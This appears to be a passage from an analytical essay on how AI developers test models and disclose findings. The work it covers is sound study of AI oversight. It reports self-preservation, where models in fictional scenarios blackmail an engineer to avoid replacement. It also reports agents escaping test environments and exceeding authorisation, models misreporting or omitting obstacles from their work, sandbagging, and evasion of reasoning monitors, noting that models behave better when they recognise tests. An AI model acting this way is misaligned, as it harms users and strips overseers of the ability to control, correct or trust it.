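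If OpenAI did hold back, fear of lawsuits is an unlikely reason, because a worker who loses a job to automation usually has no legal claim against the company that built the software. But a forecast of mass unemployment could lead politicians to tax or restrict AI.

OpenAI's other publications from that period focus on what AI can do at work and how people use it. In GDPval, a test OpenAI released in September 2025, experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's on tasks from 44 occupations. It is a capability evaluation, and OpenAI reported that a rival's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, did best. In a December report on OpenAI's business customers, workers estimated that AI saved them 40 to 60 minutes a day. Neither the test nor the report can show whether employers hired fewer people because of AI.

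For its Economic Index, which began in February 2025, Anthropic used software to sort about a million conversations with Claude by the occupational tasks they resembled, without having people read them. In the first report, Claude helped someone with a task in 57% of uses and did the task for them in 43%. By September 2025, the share of conversations in which users handed over a whole task with little further discussion had risen from 27% to 39%. Anthropic also released the data in summarised form so outside economists could run their own analyses.

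These results are less comfortable than an estimate of time saved, because they suggest that people are increasingly letting Claude do the work alone. But they measure use, and more automation could come with either fewer jobs or more output from the same workers. Anthropic also had less reason to avoid the subject, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly predicted large losses of entry-level office jobs, and evidence that customers trust Claude with whole tasks is good advertising. The index shows that a developer can regularly measure economic effects and publish the results, though it leaves open how Anthropic would treat a finding that contradicted its message.

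### Persuasion leaves the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion, a social risk, as a possible reason to block a release. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and could not release a model that remained a high risk in any of these categories after safeguards. It had working tests for persuasion, and in 2024 it rated GPT-4o a medium risk because the model's written arguments had slightly exceeded the threshold.

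In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories. It now required a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

OpenAI had already been measuring persuasion, so measurability can't explain the decision. The last condition gives a better reason. A cyberattack can do great damage within hours, whereas propaganda usually needs time to work, and journalists and opponents can respond to it. The framework also defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it is hard to show that persuasive text would cause harm on that scale.

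Critics thought OpenAI had given the risk too little weight. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology and democracy, argued that persuasion could be especially dangerous for children and for people in authoritarian states. OpenAI's rules against political campaigning also depend on the company detecting violations after release, while the old threshold applied before release.

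OpenAI's persuasion tests measured a capability, so this episode complicates the idea that companies favour capability tests in general. Companies may prefer to test capabilities they can sell, and few would want to advertise that their models can change voters' minds. OpenAI's written criteria still lend some support to the priority explanation, because they could exclude other risks too.

The evidence on persuasion has since become stronger. AISI's collaborators found that AI models could out-persuade expert humans in text conversations. As a signatory of the EU code, OpenAI must still assess harmful manipulation, but its own rules don't have to make a release depend on the result.

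### The FTC's inquiry of 2026

Government agencies can obtain internal documents without waiting for an injured user to sue. On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, which relies on a person familiar with the inquiry, the agency asked for:

- documents about safety incidents
- documents about safeguards
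- marketing materials
- details of privacy policies

The inquiry concerns possible violations of consumer protection law. Investigators can use the requested marketing materials to compare what a company told customers about safety with what its own records show, much as the states did with Meta. An earlier FTC demand to OpenAI went further, asking for the company's studies of what consumers understood about its products, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

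The FTC also planned to question executives under its own powers, and on October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November, it had taken no formal action against either company. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned prospective investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

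None of the reported requests mentions research on jobs or asks specifically for studies of users' mental health. The demands followed incidents in which AI agents broke into websites or misled people, so they should most directly affect records of how agents behave. A company might respond by testing agents more carefully before release, and it might also tell staff to write less down.

Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the FTC was also investigating METR, an outside evaluator that both companies had used to analyse incidents. Curi's source expected the agency to send demands to third-party organisations later. METR's records could help the FTC find out what happened, but an evaluator with a small budget may hesitate to study the next incident if doing so brings legal bills. Developers may also become less willing to share raw records with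 outsiders.

### Safe harbours for disclosure

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from some legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed one for outside researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Developers would promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for good-faith testing that followed agreed rules on disclosing flaws. This would make third-party evaluation easier, but it wouldn't protect a developer that found a fault in its own product.

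The RISE Act, a bill that US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield AI developers from some civil claims when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their products at work. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and the specification that guides the model's behaviour. The protection would not cover reckless or deliberate wrongdoing. The bill would give companies a reason to disclose, but it wouldn't affect a case like the Raine family's, because Adam used ChatGPT himself rather than through a professional.

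A 2005 American law lets hospitals report safety analyses to approved organisations. Plaintiffs generally can't obtain those analyses or use them in court, though they can still use the patient's medical records. A similar rule for AI would make companies less afraid to commission internal studies, but it could also hide evidence of what they knew. If Meta had been able to protect Mercury under such a rule, the public might never have learned of it.

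The way the US government now collects incident reports has increased the need for some protection. In October 2026, President Trump's Super Intelligence Force told all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. Companies must therefore report to a group co-chaired by Andrew Ferguson, who also chairs the FTC, the agency investigating them.

A narrower safe harbour could protect only findings that a company publishes promptly. Plaintiffs could still sue over the harm and use every other document, but they could not cite the published study as proof that the company knew. OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis would probably qualify, but Meta's Mercury study would not. Companies would still be free not to investigate, so the rule would work best alongside a duty to test.

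## Propensity findings that were published: from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-6.1 Astra

AI developers have published unflattering findings about how their models behave, even though no safe harbour protects them. The best-known finding comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a language model released in May 2025.

### Blackmail in an invented office

In the test, Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an affair. Anthropic instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, and built the scenario so that the model could do little except blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced.

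Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared its values. The rate was even higher when the new system had different values. Opus 4 also attempted blackmail more often than earlier Claude models did. When Anthropic gave it more options, it usually chose milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. In the system card, Anthropic described extreme actions as rare and difficult to elicit, but more common than in earlier models. Because the 84% rate comes from one carefully arranged situation, it is very weak evidence of how often Opus 4 would threaten anyone in ordinary use.

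A developer that publishes a finding of blackmail can't control how people repeat it. The BBC's headline was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", though the article explained that the company and its emails were fictional. Sixteen months later, the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* included the blackmail in a list of recent incidents and didn't mention that the victim was invented.

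The same system card contained a harsher judgement that got less attention. Apollo Research had tested an early version of Opus 4 and found so much scheming that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic said the early version had been too willing to follow harmful instructions, a problem the company said it had largely fixed before launch. Few companies publish an outside tester's advice against releasing their product, though doing so is easier when the advice concerns an earlier version.

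Critics accused Anthropic of scaremongering. Some objected that its researchers had kept revising the scenario until the model resorted to blackmail. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company more broadly of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would suit it. In July 2025, researchers at AISI had made a more careful criticism of the field, comparing studies of AI scheming with the 1970s research on teaching apes language, which had relied too much on anecdotes and too little on control conditions.

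Anthropic answered that it had deliberately built the situation to find failures before they happened in real use. Jan Leike, who led some of its safety research, said such behaviour was the reason to test models thoroughly. Another researcher, Aengus Lynch, pointed out that other models did this too.

The critics were right that a cornered model's behaviour is poor evidence of how often a model will misbehave. But a contrived test can still be useful. If a model will threaten someone in even one plausible situation, a company that gives it access to private email should know, just as an engineer wants to know the load at which a beam fails, even if nobody plans to reach it.

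### Testing competitors' models

In June 2025, Anthropic backed up Lynch's point with *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. In the main blackmail test, the model's assigned goal conflicted with a fictional company's new direction, and an executive planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. OpenAI's o3 often misunderstood the scenario, so Anthropic adapted it for that model, which then resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs.

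In the study's control conditions, where the model faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals, the blackmail disappeared. Anthropic also said it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments, and it released the code so others could repeat the tests.

Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55.1% of the time when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation seemed real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was probably in a test. Anthropic did not assign these beliefs at random, so something else about the runs may explain part of the difference. But the gap suggests that a model can look much safer when it recognises a test, which complicates all tests of this kind.

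The study changed how the blackmail findings affected Anthropic's reputation. Blackmail had been a story about Claude in May, but in June TechCrunch's headline said that most AI models, "not just Claude", would resort to it. Anthropic's product still had the joint highest rate, but a customer who was put off by the result couldn't avoid the problem by switching to Google. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to test its rivals, as well as a scientific one, because the comparison showed that the behaviour didn't come from a peculiarity of its own training.

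OpenAI and Anthropic went further that August by testing each other's public models. They relaxed some safeguards on outside use so the tests could run. VentureBeat reported that both companies found that reasoning models, including o3 and the Claude 4 models, resisted jailbreaks well, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. Anthropic was not acutely worried about sabotage or loss of control by any of the models, but it was somewhat worried about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3. Claude Opus 4 resisted misuse better than OpenAI's chat models but also showed some sycophancy.

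Neither company could call the other uniquely unsafe without inviting the same treatment. This makes taking part easier but might also encourage polite reports. Anthropic still criticized OpenAI's chat models, which suggests that the politeness had limits.

The timing also reduced the damage to OpenAI, because GPT-5 had replaced the tested models three weeks before the reports came out. In its own report, OpenAI praised GPT-5's "substantial improvements in areas like sycophancy, hallucination, and misuse resistance". OpenAI could then use the weaknesses that the exchange had exposed in its old models to advertise the new one.

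### Low rates and candour as publicity

*Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* predicted this use in early 2024, warning that laboratories would use propensity evaluations for safetywashing and were already using them to claim that their systems had reached certain levels of safety.

GPT-6 Astra's launch in September 2026 fits the prediction. OpenAI told customers that they could trust Astra's judgement with more of their work, and offered its planted-target test as evidence. In that test, with production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised targets in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI also reported in the system card that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks based on the company's internal work.

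A 0% result doesn't show that a model never misbehaves, though a customer could easily read it that way. If a model misbehaves in none of *n* independent runs, the usual 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*. Finding no misbehavior in 300 runs is therefore compatible with a rate as high as 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million similar tasks. The limit also applies only to situations like those in the test, and Astra misbehaved more than Sol in AISI's supply-chain test.

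Recognition of tests creates a further problem, which the Opus 4 figures can illustrate. Suppose that a model resorts to blackmail in 6.5% of the runs it recognises as tests and 55.1% of the others. If it recognises a fraction *q* of the runs, the measured rate will be

6.5% × *q* + 55.1% × (1 − *q*)

This comes to about 45% when the model recognises 20% of the tests, and about 11% when it recognises 90%. A later model that was better at spotting tests could look four times as safe without behaving any better in situations it treated as real. A falling rate is therefore weak evidence of improvement unless the tester also measures how often the model recognises tests. These figures come from a different model and a different kind of misbehaviour, so they don't show that Astra's improvement isn't real.

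OpenAI itself disclosed much of the uncertainty about Astra's alignment. Developers often monitor a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. In its safety overview, OpenAI said that Astra-class models could evade this monitoring in adversarial tests, mostly ones in which researchers had told them to do so. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI also acknowledged in the system card that it would probably be unable to catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was sabotaging safety-related tasks it disliked. Transformer still thought that the card's extensive results suggested a better-aligned model. But someone who read the whole card would be more cautious than someone who had seen only the launch slogan about Astra's alignment.

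OpenAI had also published a bad propensity result about a model it was launching, without a better model to sell alongside it. In the system card for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI listed the six most important things to know about them. The first item included the finding that GPT-5.6 had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, along with the reassuring news that GPT-5.6 had not reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

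High rates can also be good publicity if customers see candour as a sign of responsibility. Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising its concern for safety, and Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* describes AI's combination of enormous risk and potential as, in some ways, the company's main selling point. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or presenting its products as so good that they are bad.

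The doom-marketing charge fits Mythos better than Opus 4, however. The skill that made Mythos dangerous was also one that customers wanted to buy, while a tendency to blackmail is a poor selling point for an office assistant. The Opus 4 result could only help sales indirectly, by persuading customers and recruits that Anthropic looks for its own faults. That would still be a commercial benefit, but it depends on the company actually running the tests.

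### What changed after the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a real company. Other developers disclosed similar cases over the following months. Until that summer, developers could plausibly say that the worst behaviour happened only in fictional workplace scenarios.

Such incidents change a company's calculations even if its models stay the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that delaying a model would cost 10 and an incident after release would cost 200. A company that puts the chance of an incident at 2% expects to lose 4 from it, so it releases the model. If a real attack persuades the company that the chance is 10%, the expected loss rises to 20 and the company will prefer to wait. Delay becomes the better choice once the chance exceeds 5%. An outside victim also makes it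 harder for the developer to keep an incident quiet, because the victim can disclose it without the developer's consent.

OpenAI changed its tests to look for the behaviour that had caused the trouble, adding the planted-target test and the alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use. It also extended monitoring to catch misbehaviour that the tests missed.

The monitoring caught another failure on September 20, when an agent that OpenAI was training to work offline found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. By mid-November, it had only recently resumed training, after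 cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Cutting off a model's internet access protects outsiders during training, but it doesn't show how the model will behave once customers connect it to their email and the web. OpenAI still needs propensity tests for that, preferably in simulations realistic enough that the model doesn't recognise them as tests.

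Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. According to the newsletter writer thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic made this commitment on its own but said that slowing development had to happen across the industry. Embedded evaluators could see failed runs and unreleased models that a system card might omit. How much the public learns will depend on what Anthropic lets the evaluators publish.

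Anthropic kept releasing models after the incidents. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace on September 12, and the company launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, Anthropic explained that its call concerned future models able to fully automate AI research. The distinction is coherent, but it also left the company free to sell its current product.

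### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI had designed the model to do more complex work with less human help. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" or in how it reported its work to users (quoted in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

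According to Jain, the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also failed to report accurately what it had or had not done, and showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. The agent that contacted a chatbot on September 20 was a different model, so the failing result did not come from that incident, although the incident may have made OpenAI less willing to take a risk.

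The model had improved in another respect, as it was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or giving up before a task is finished. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its permissions while still letting it push through obstacles. This helps explain why capability tests alone can mislead. An agent that ignores a restriction may complete more tasks and score higher, unless the test penalises the violation.

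Jain named the behaviours but not their rates, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI had set the standard before it saw the results. This matters because the Preparedness Framework set no maximum rate for such behaviour. The decision shows that a propensity finding can stop a release at OpenAI, but not which findings would stop a future release.

OpenAI was embarrassed despite its restraint. Gangwar (2026) wrote in Android Authority, under the headline *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, that the model had also "cheated, and accessed apps without permission". A reader who saw only the headline might think worse of OpenAI than of a company that had run no such tests.

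The decision was easier because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before, so it was giving up an improvement rather than its main product. An agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work is also a poor product for the businesses OpenAI hopes to sell to. Safety and commercial interests therefore aligned, which they do not when users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

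The next model helps show how firm the bar was. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after the news about 6.1 and days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. According to the system card, quoted at length in thezvi's newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting" its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

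OpenAI shelved one model partly because the model reported its work badly, then released GPT-6.2, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra in a closely related way. GPT-6.2's fault may have been much milder, and it seems not to have had the shelved model's trouble with staying in scope. Without comparable rates for the two models, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company fixed the problem or relaxed its standard. OpenAI did publish GPT-6.2's unfavourable comparison with GPT-6 Astra when it was about to sell the new model, as it had done with GPT-5.6.

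### Anthropic's prospectus

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic made public the registration statement for its stock-market listing. US law requires such a document to describe the risks to investors, and buyers of the shares can sue if it contains an important falsehood or omission. The website The State of AI contrasts this filing with Anthropic's earlier warnings, which it says were easy to make because they helped set the company apart from its rivals.

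Legal liability makes false reassurance expensive, but it also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, because nobody sues over a listed risk that never happened. The 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing are therefore weaker evidence of candour than they seem. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Even so, Anthropic's section is unusually long. A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts it at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing by Facebook's parent company.

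Statements about what has already happened are more informative than statements about what could happen. Anthropic's S-1 filing said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A draft that Reuters saw in September said that models' possible awareness of being tested placed "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (Hindustan Times, *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*).

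These admissions are damaging for a company that sells itself on safety, because they suggest that Anthropic may become less able to support its claims about Claude's behaviour, including the favourable ones. They are also hard to dismiss as doom marketing, because admitting that its tests are getting less reliable doesn't make Anthropic's product sound more powerful in a way customers would pay for.

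The filing was more guarded about blackmail, warning that advanced models might resist shutdown and show behaviour "resembling blackmail". According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, Anthropic presented this as a concern about future systems and did not say that Claude currently behaves this way. Opus 4 had behaved this way 17 months earlier, in a simulation with an invented engineer. US courts have allowed investors to sue over filings that described a problem as hypothetical when it had already occurred. Anthropic can reasonably answer that a simulation is not an incident and that it had published the result itself. But the filing's wording is less frank than that of the 2025 system card.

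*Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) also quotes the company's warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". The filing added that Anthropic could face lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and damage to its reputation if people believed its models were manipulative, even if nobody was harmed. A published test of blackmail in a fictional office could create that perception.

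Political backlash is another risk. Anthropic wrote that its public positions had attracted criticism from influential politicians and could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc reports that the company said it might face investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. It still expected to continue its political advocacy. The risk was real, because the government had already imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models and President Trump had called AI leaders' fears "a hoax".

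These warnings support part of the pressure explanation. A company's lawyers evidently think that being open about safety can hurt it legally and politically. But in the same document, Anthropic plans to accept some of that harm, which a company guided only by short-term advantage would be less likely to do.

Readers disagreed about how candid the filing was. Nolan called its warnings perhaps the wildest ever from a company seeking to go public. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic wanted investors to pay for increasingly autonomous systems while admitting that "capability could outpace safety". The filing seemed muted to thezvi, who knows the company's earlier warnings well. He said it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's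 willingness to pay for safety.

Both readings are reasonable, since the filing is extreme compared with those of other technology companies but mild compared with what some of Anthropic's staff say. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, which is far more specific than a warning that AI "could" pose existential risks.

Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects instead that the filing details the risks to investors but contains little about harm to everyone else. It mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. He wants a second document, a public risk statement, based on a register of AI harms he built with Oxfam. He has an interest in promoting the register, but the gap he identifies follows from the purpose of a prospectus, which is designed to protect shareholders and so covers societal impact only where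 it could cost the company money.

The draft filing also gave no figure for Anthropic's spending on safety, though it called this work resource-intensive and its returns unclear. In September, the company had said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. That number covers much more than evaluation, and one week may not be typical.

### Why these findings came out

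Anthropic could publish the blackmail result partly because the victim was fictional. It could also truthfully tell customers that it had seen nothing similar in real use, and it soon had figures showing that competitors' models behaved much the same way. In the August exchange, both companies accepted criticism at the same time, and OpenAI had already replaced the models that performed worst. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had another flagship on the market and could describe the failure as proof of high standards. Anthropic's admission that alignment is getting harder to measure appeared in a document where omitting an important risk could lead to a lawsuit.

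The GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 system cards are harder to explain this way. In each, OpenAI reported that the model it was releasing behaved worse in some respect than its predecessor, and the finding involved no invented victim, rival or replacement that might have softened the news. Public attention to rogue agents may have made it risky to say nothing about GPT-6.2's result, but GPT-5.6 came out before the attack on Hugging Face. Habit may be part of the explanation, because once a company regularly compares each model with its predecessor, readers of the last card would notice if it left out a comparison that went badly.

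## Reasons for testing capability first

A developer with nothing to hide might still test capability first. There are serious arguments for doing so, and companies have written some of them into their safety policies.

### A model that lacks the skill

A model that can't design a virus can't cause a pandemic by designing one, whatever its tendencies, whoever is using it, and even if somebody steals it and removes its safeguards. A good result on a propensity test offers less protection, because a jailbreak may still get a well-behaved model to help a terrorist.

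OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states this argument clearly. The company wrote that "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to release, because even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and hacking.

Capability tests stop being reassuring once a model has the skill. OpenAI warned in the same document that this would happen soon, and in September 2026 it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. Testing again whether Astra can break into well-defended systems would add little. The urgent questions are whether people can misuse the skill and whether the model will use it unasked.

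OpenAI's framework includes a written rule for testing capability first and propensity second. It lists "Undermining Safeguards", meaning a model's "ability and propensity" to deceive or sabotage its overseers, as a subject for research and sets no thresholds for it. Once a model reaches a High or Critical level in a tracked skill such as hacking, OpenAI's safeguards must also hold up against any such tendency that the company has discovered.

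A company discovers a model's tendencies only if it tests for them, and good propensity tests take time to build. OpenAI designed its planted-target test only weeks before it released Astra, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If a company waits to build such tests until its model reaches a capability threshold, the model may have the skill before the company has a good test of how the model will use it.

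A model's failure on a capability test can also mislead, because better elicitation might have brought out the skill. A model might even fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging and OpenAI classes as partly a propensity. Testers therefore can't always establish what a model can do without studying how it tends to behave.

Developers can respond to this doubt by assuming that a model has the skill in question. Under its 2025 policy, since replaced, Anthropic treated a model as over a threshold unless the company could show that the model was well below it. *All the lab's AI safety plans* gives Claude Opus 4 as an example. This rule avoids false reassurance, but the developer then needs safeguards even if the model lacks the skill.

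The argument for testing capability first doesn't apply to many everyday harms. Chatbots can already flatter users and discriminate against job applicants, so evaluators can't justify postponing tests for these harms by saying that chatbots lack the ability.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A developer can retrain a biased chatbot and compensate the people it harmed, but can't recall a virus once it has been released, so it makes sense to spend more on preventing irreversible harms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) examines why companies' safety frameworks cover only selected dangers, and describes the frameworks as a way to manage large-scale risks to public safety and national security.

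OpenAI follows the same reasoning in requiring that a tracked harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. The harm must also be "net new", meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. This would exclude much ordinary fraud and propaganda.

These rules rank harms but don't show which measurement would prevent them. Suppose a disaster requires a model to have a skill, someone or the model itself to attempt the harm, and the safeguards to fail. With invented probabilities of 50%, 2% and 10%, the risk is 0.1%. A test that proved the skill absent would reduce the risk to zero. If the test proved the skill present, the risk would be 0.2%, and further capability testing could not lower it. A propensity test that helped the developer halve the rate of attempts would halve the risk.

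OpenAI's criteria favour capability testing by definition, because the company counts a risk as measurable only if it can find "capability evaluations that measure capabilities that closely track" the potential harm. A danger that came mainly from a model's tendencies would fail this condition, even if it was irreversible and somebody had a good propensity test for it. OpenAI doesn't explain the restriction where it sets out the criteria. *How we think about safety and alignment* comes closer to giving a reason when it describes evaluations that focus on "capabilities that unlock potentially harmful behaviors". If a model needs a skill before it can behave harmfully, testing for the skill can give an earlier warning.

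The criteria may change, because OpenAI began rewriting the framework after the attack on Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

The newsletter writer thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's framework covers only specific dangers that somebody has already named and can measure. He accepted that a company can reasonably leave out harms that society can deal with after they start, but he thought persuasion might not be one of them, since the people a model had persuaded might not want to stop it.

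Governments have given less detailed reasons. Peter Kyle's letter about the UK institute cited the growth of capabilities relevant to national security, while the US centre's mandate referred to "demonstrable risks" without explaining the choice.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman later made a stronger argument for watching capability. They said even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If they are right, a perfect record on propensity tests would not be enough. They proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which developers could raise as safety techniques improved.

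### A trigger that testers can measure

A safety framework needs a trigger for stronger safeguards, and capability is one of the more practical choices. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares several options. The computing power used in training is easy to measure, but a small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless. A limit on risk itself would be more direct. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* gives the example of barring an AI system from raising the likelihood of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. But that likelihood is hard to estimate, because AI has no long record of failures like the one aviation regulators use to estimate the chance of a crash.

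The forum compares thresholds based on capability, computing power and risk, and calls capability thresholds "an effective compromise" between the other two. It doesn't consider thresholds for behaviour. It acknowledges that capability is a proxy for risk and may miss how people use a system after release. This is a real written rationale, although it comes from an industry body whose members must follow the thresholds.

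Capability tests can also give early warning because tasks vary in difficulty. A model that fails an easy version of a dangerous task will probably fail the hard one, so testers can set a warning threshold well below the danger level. Rare misbehaviour is harder to rule out. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs with no misbehaviour, which would cost about $1.3 million if each run cost as much as Astra's attacks on AISI's hardened network. Ruling out a rate above 1 in a million would cost a thousand times as much.

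Developers can still set thresholds for more common misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate policy for meeting its legal duties, has three tiers for loss of control, which take account of a model's autonomy, ability to deceive and potential to act without permission. A model in the first tier deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. In the second it can reliably evade detection, and in the third OpenAI can no longer rule out that it is evading human control. The tiers are only a partial answer, because they mostly describe how well a model can deceive rather than how often it does. OpenAI also calls most of them exploratory.

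The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a behavioural standard can decide a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process in which models need a safety review to move from research to internal use and then to release. The process also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

Capability isn't always easy to measure either. Altman and Brockman wanted to base their limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI published.

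A model that crossed the first of these limits would face a check of its monitorability, or how reliably overseers can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions. The capability limit would then trigger a test of something close to a propensity, because a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

Waiting for a threshold before testing for unsafe propensities risks testing too late. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a model for writing code, these propensities tend to emerge unpredictably as models grow, which is a reason to test for them regularly. But the report includes three tests of biological capability and only one propensity assessment, which checked whether the model contradicted what it knew.

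### Can propensity tests predict behaviour?

A company might reasonably spend less on propensity tests if their results don't carry over to other situations. In *PropensityBench* (2025), OpenAI's o3 misbehaved in 2.2% of standard tests and its o4-mini in 7.8%, but under pressure the rates for such models rose as high as 59.3%. A customer who saw only the standard results would badly misjudge the models. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) criticises a cheaper method, in which researchers describe a situation and rate the model's answer. That answer may differ from what the model does as an agent with access to real tools.

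Capability scores have similar problems. Astra's score on the same puzzle games depended heavily on the harness. Voudouris and colleagues cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that nearly half tested something without an agreed definition and fewer than one in six used statistical tests to support comparisons. The unreliability of other evaluations is therefore a weak reason to prefer a capability test unless that test is more reliable.

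*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* offers a way to make propensity results more general. Suppose that a model must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, at $15. A very cautious model will take the $10 and a reckless one will gamble on the $500, so both too much and too little caution lead to the wrong answer. The researchers represent this with the formula

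*P*(success) = *A* · *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *l*)) · *σ*(*a*(*u* − *θ*))

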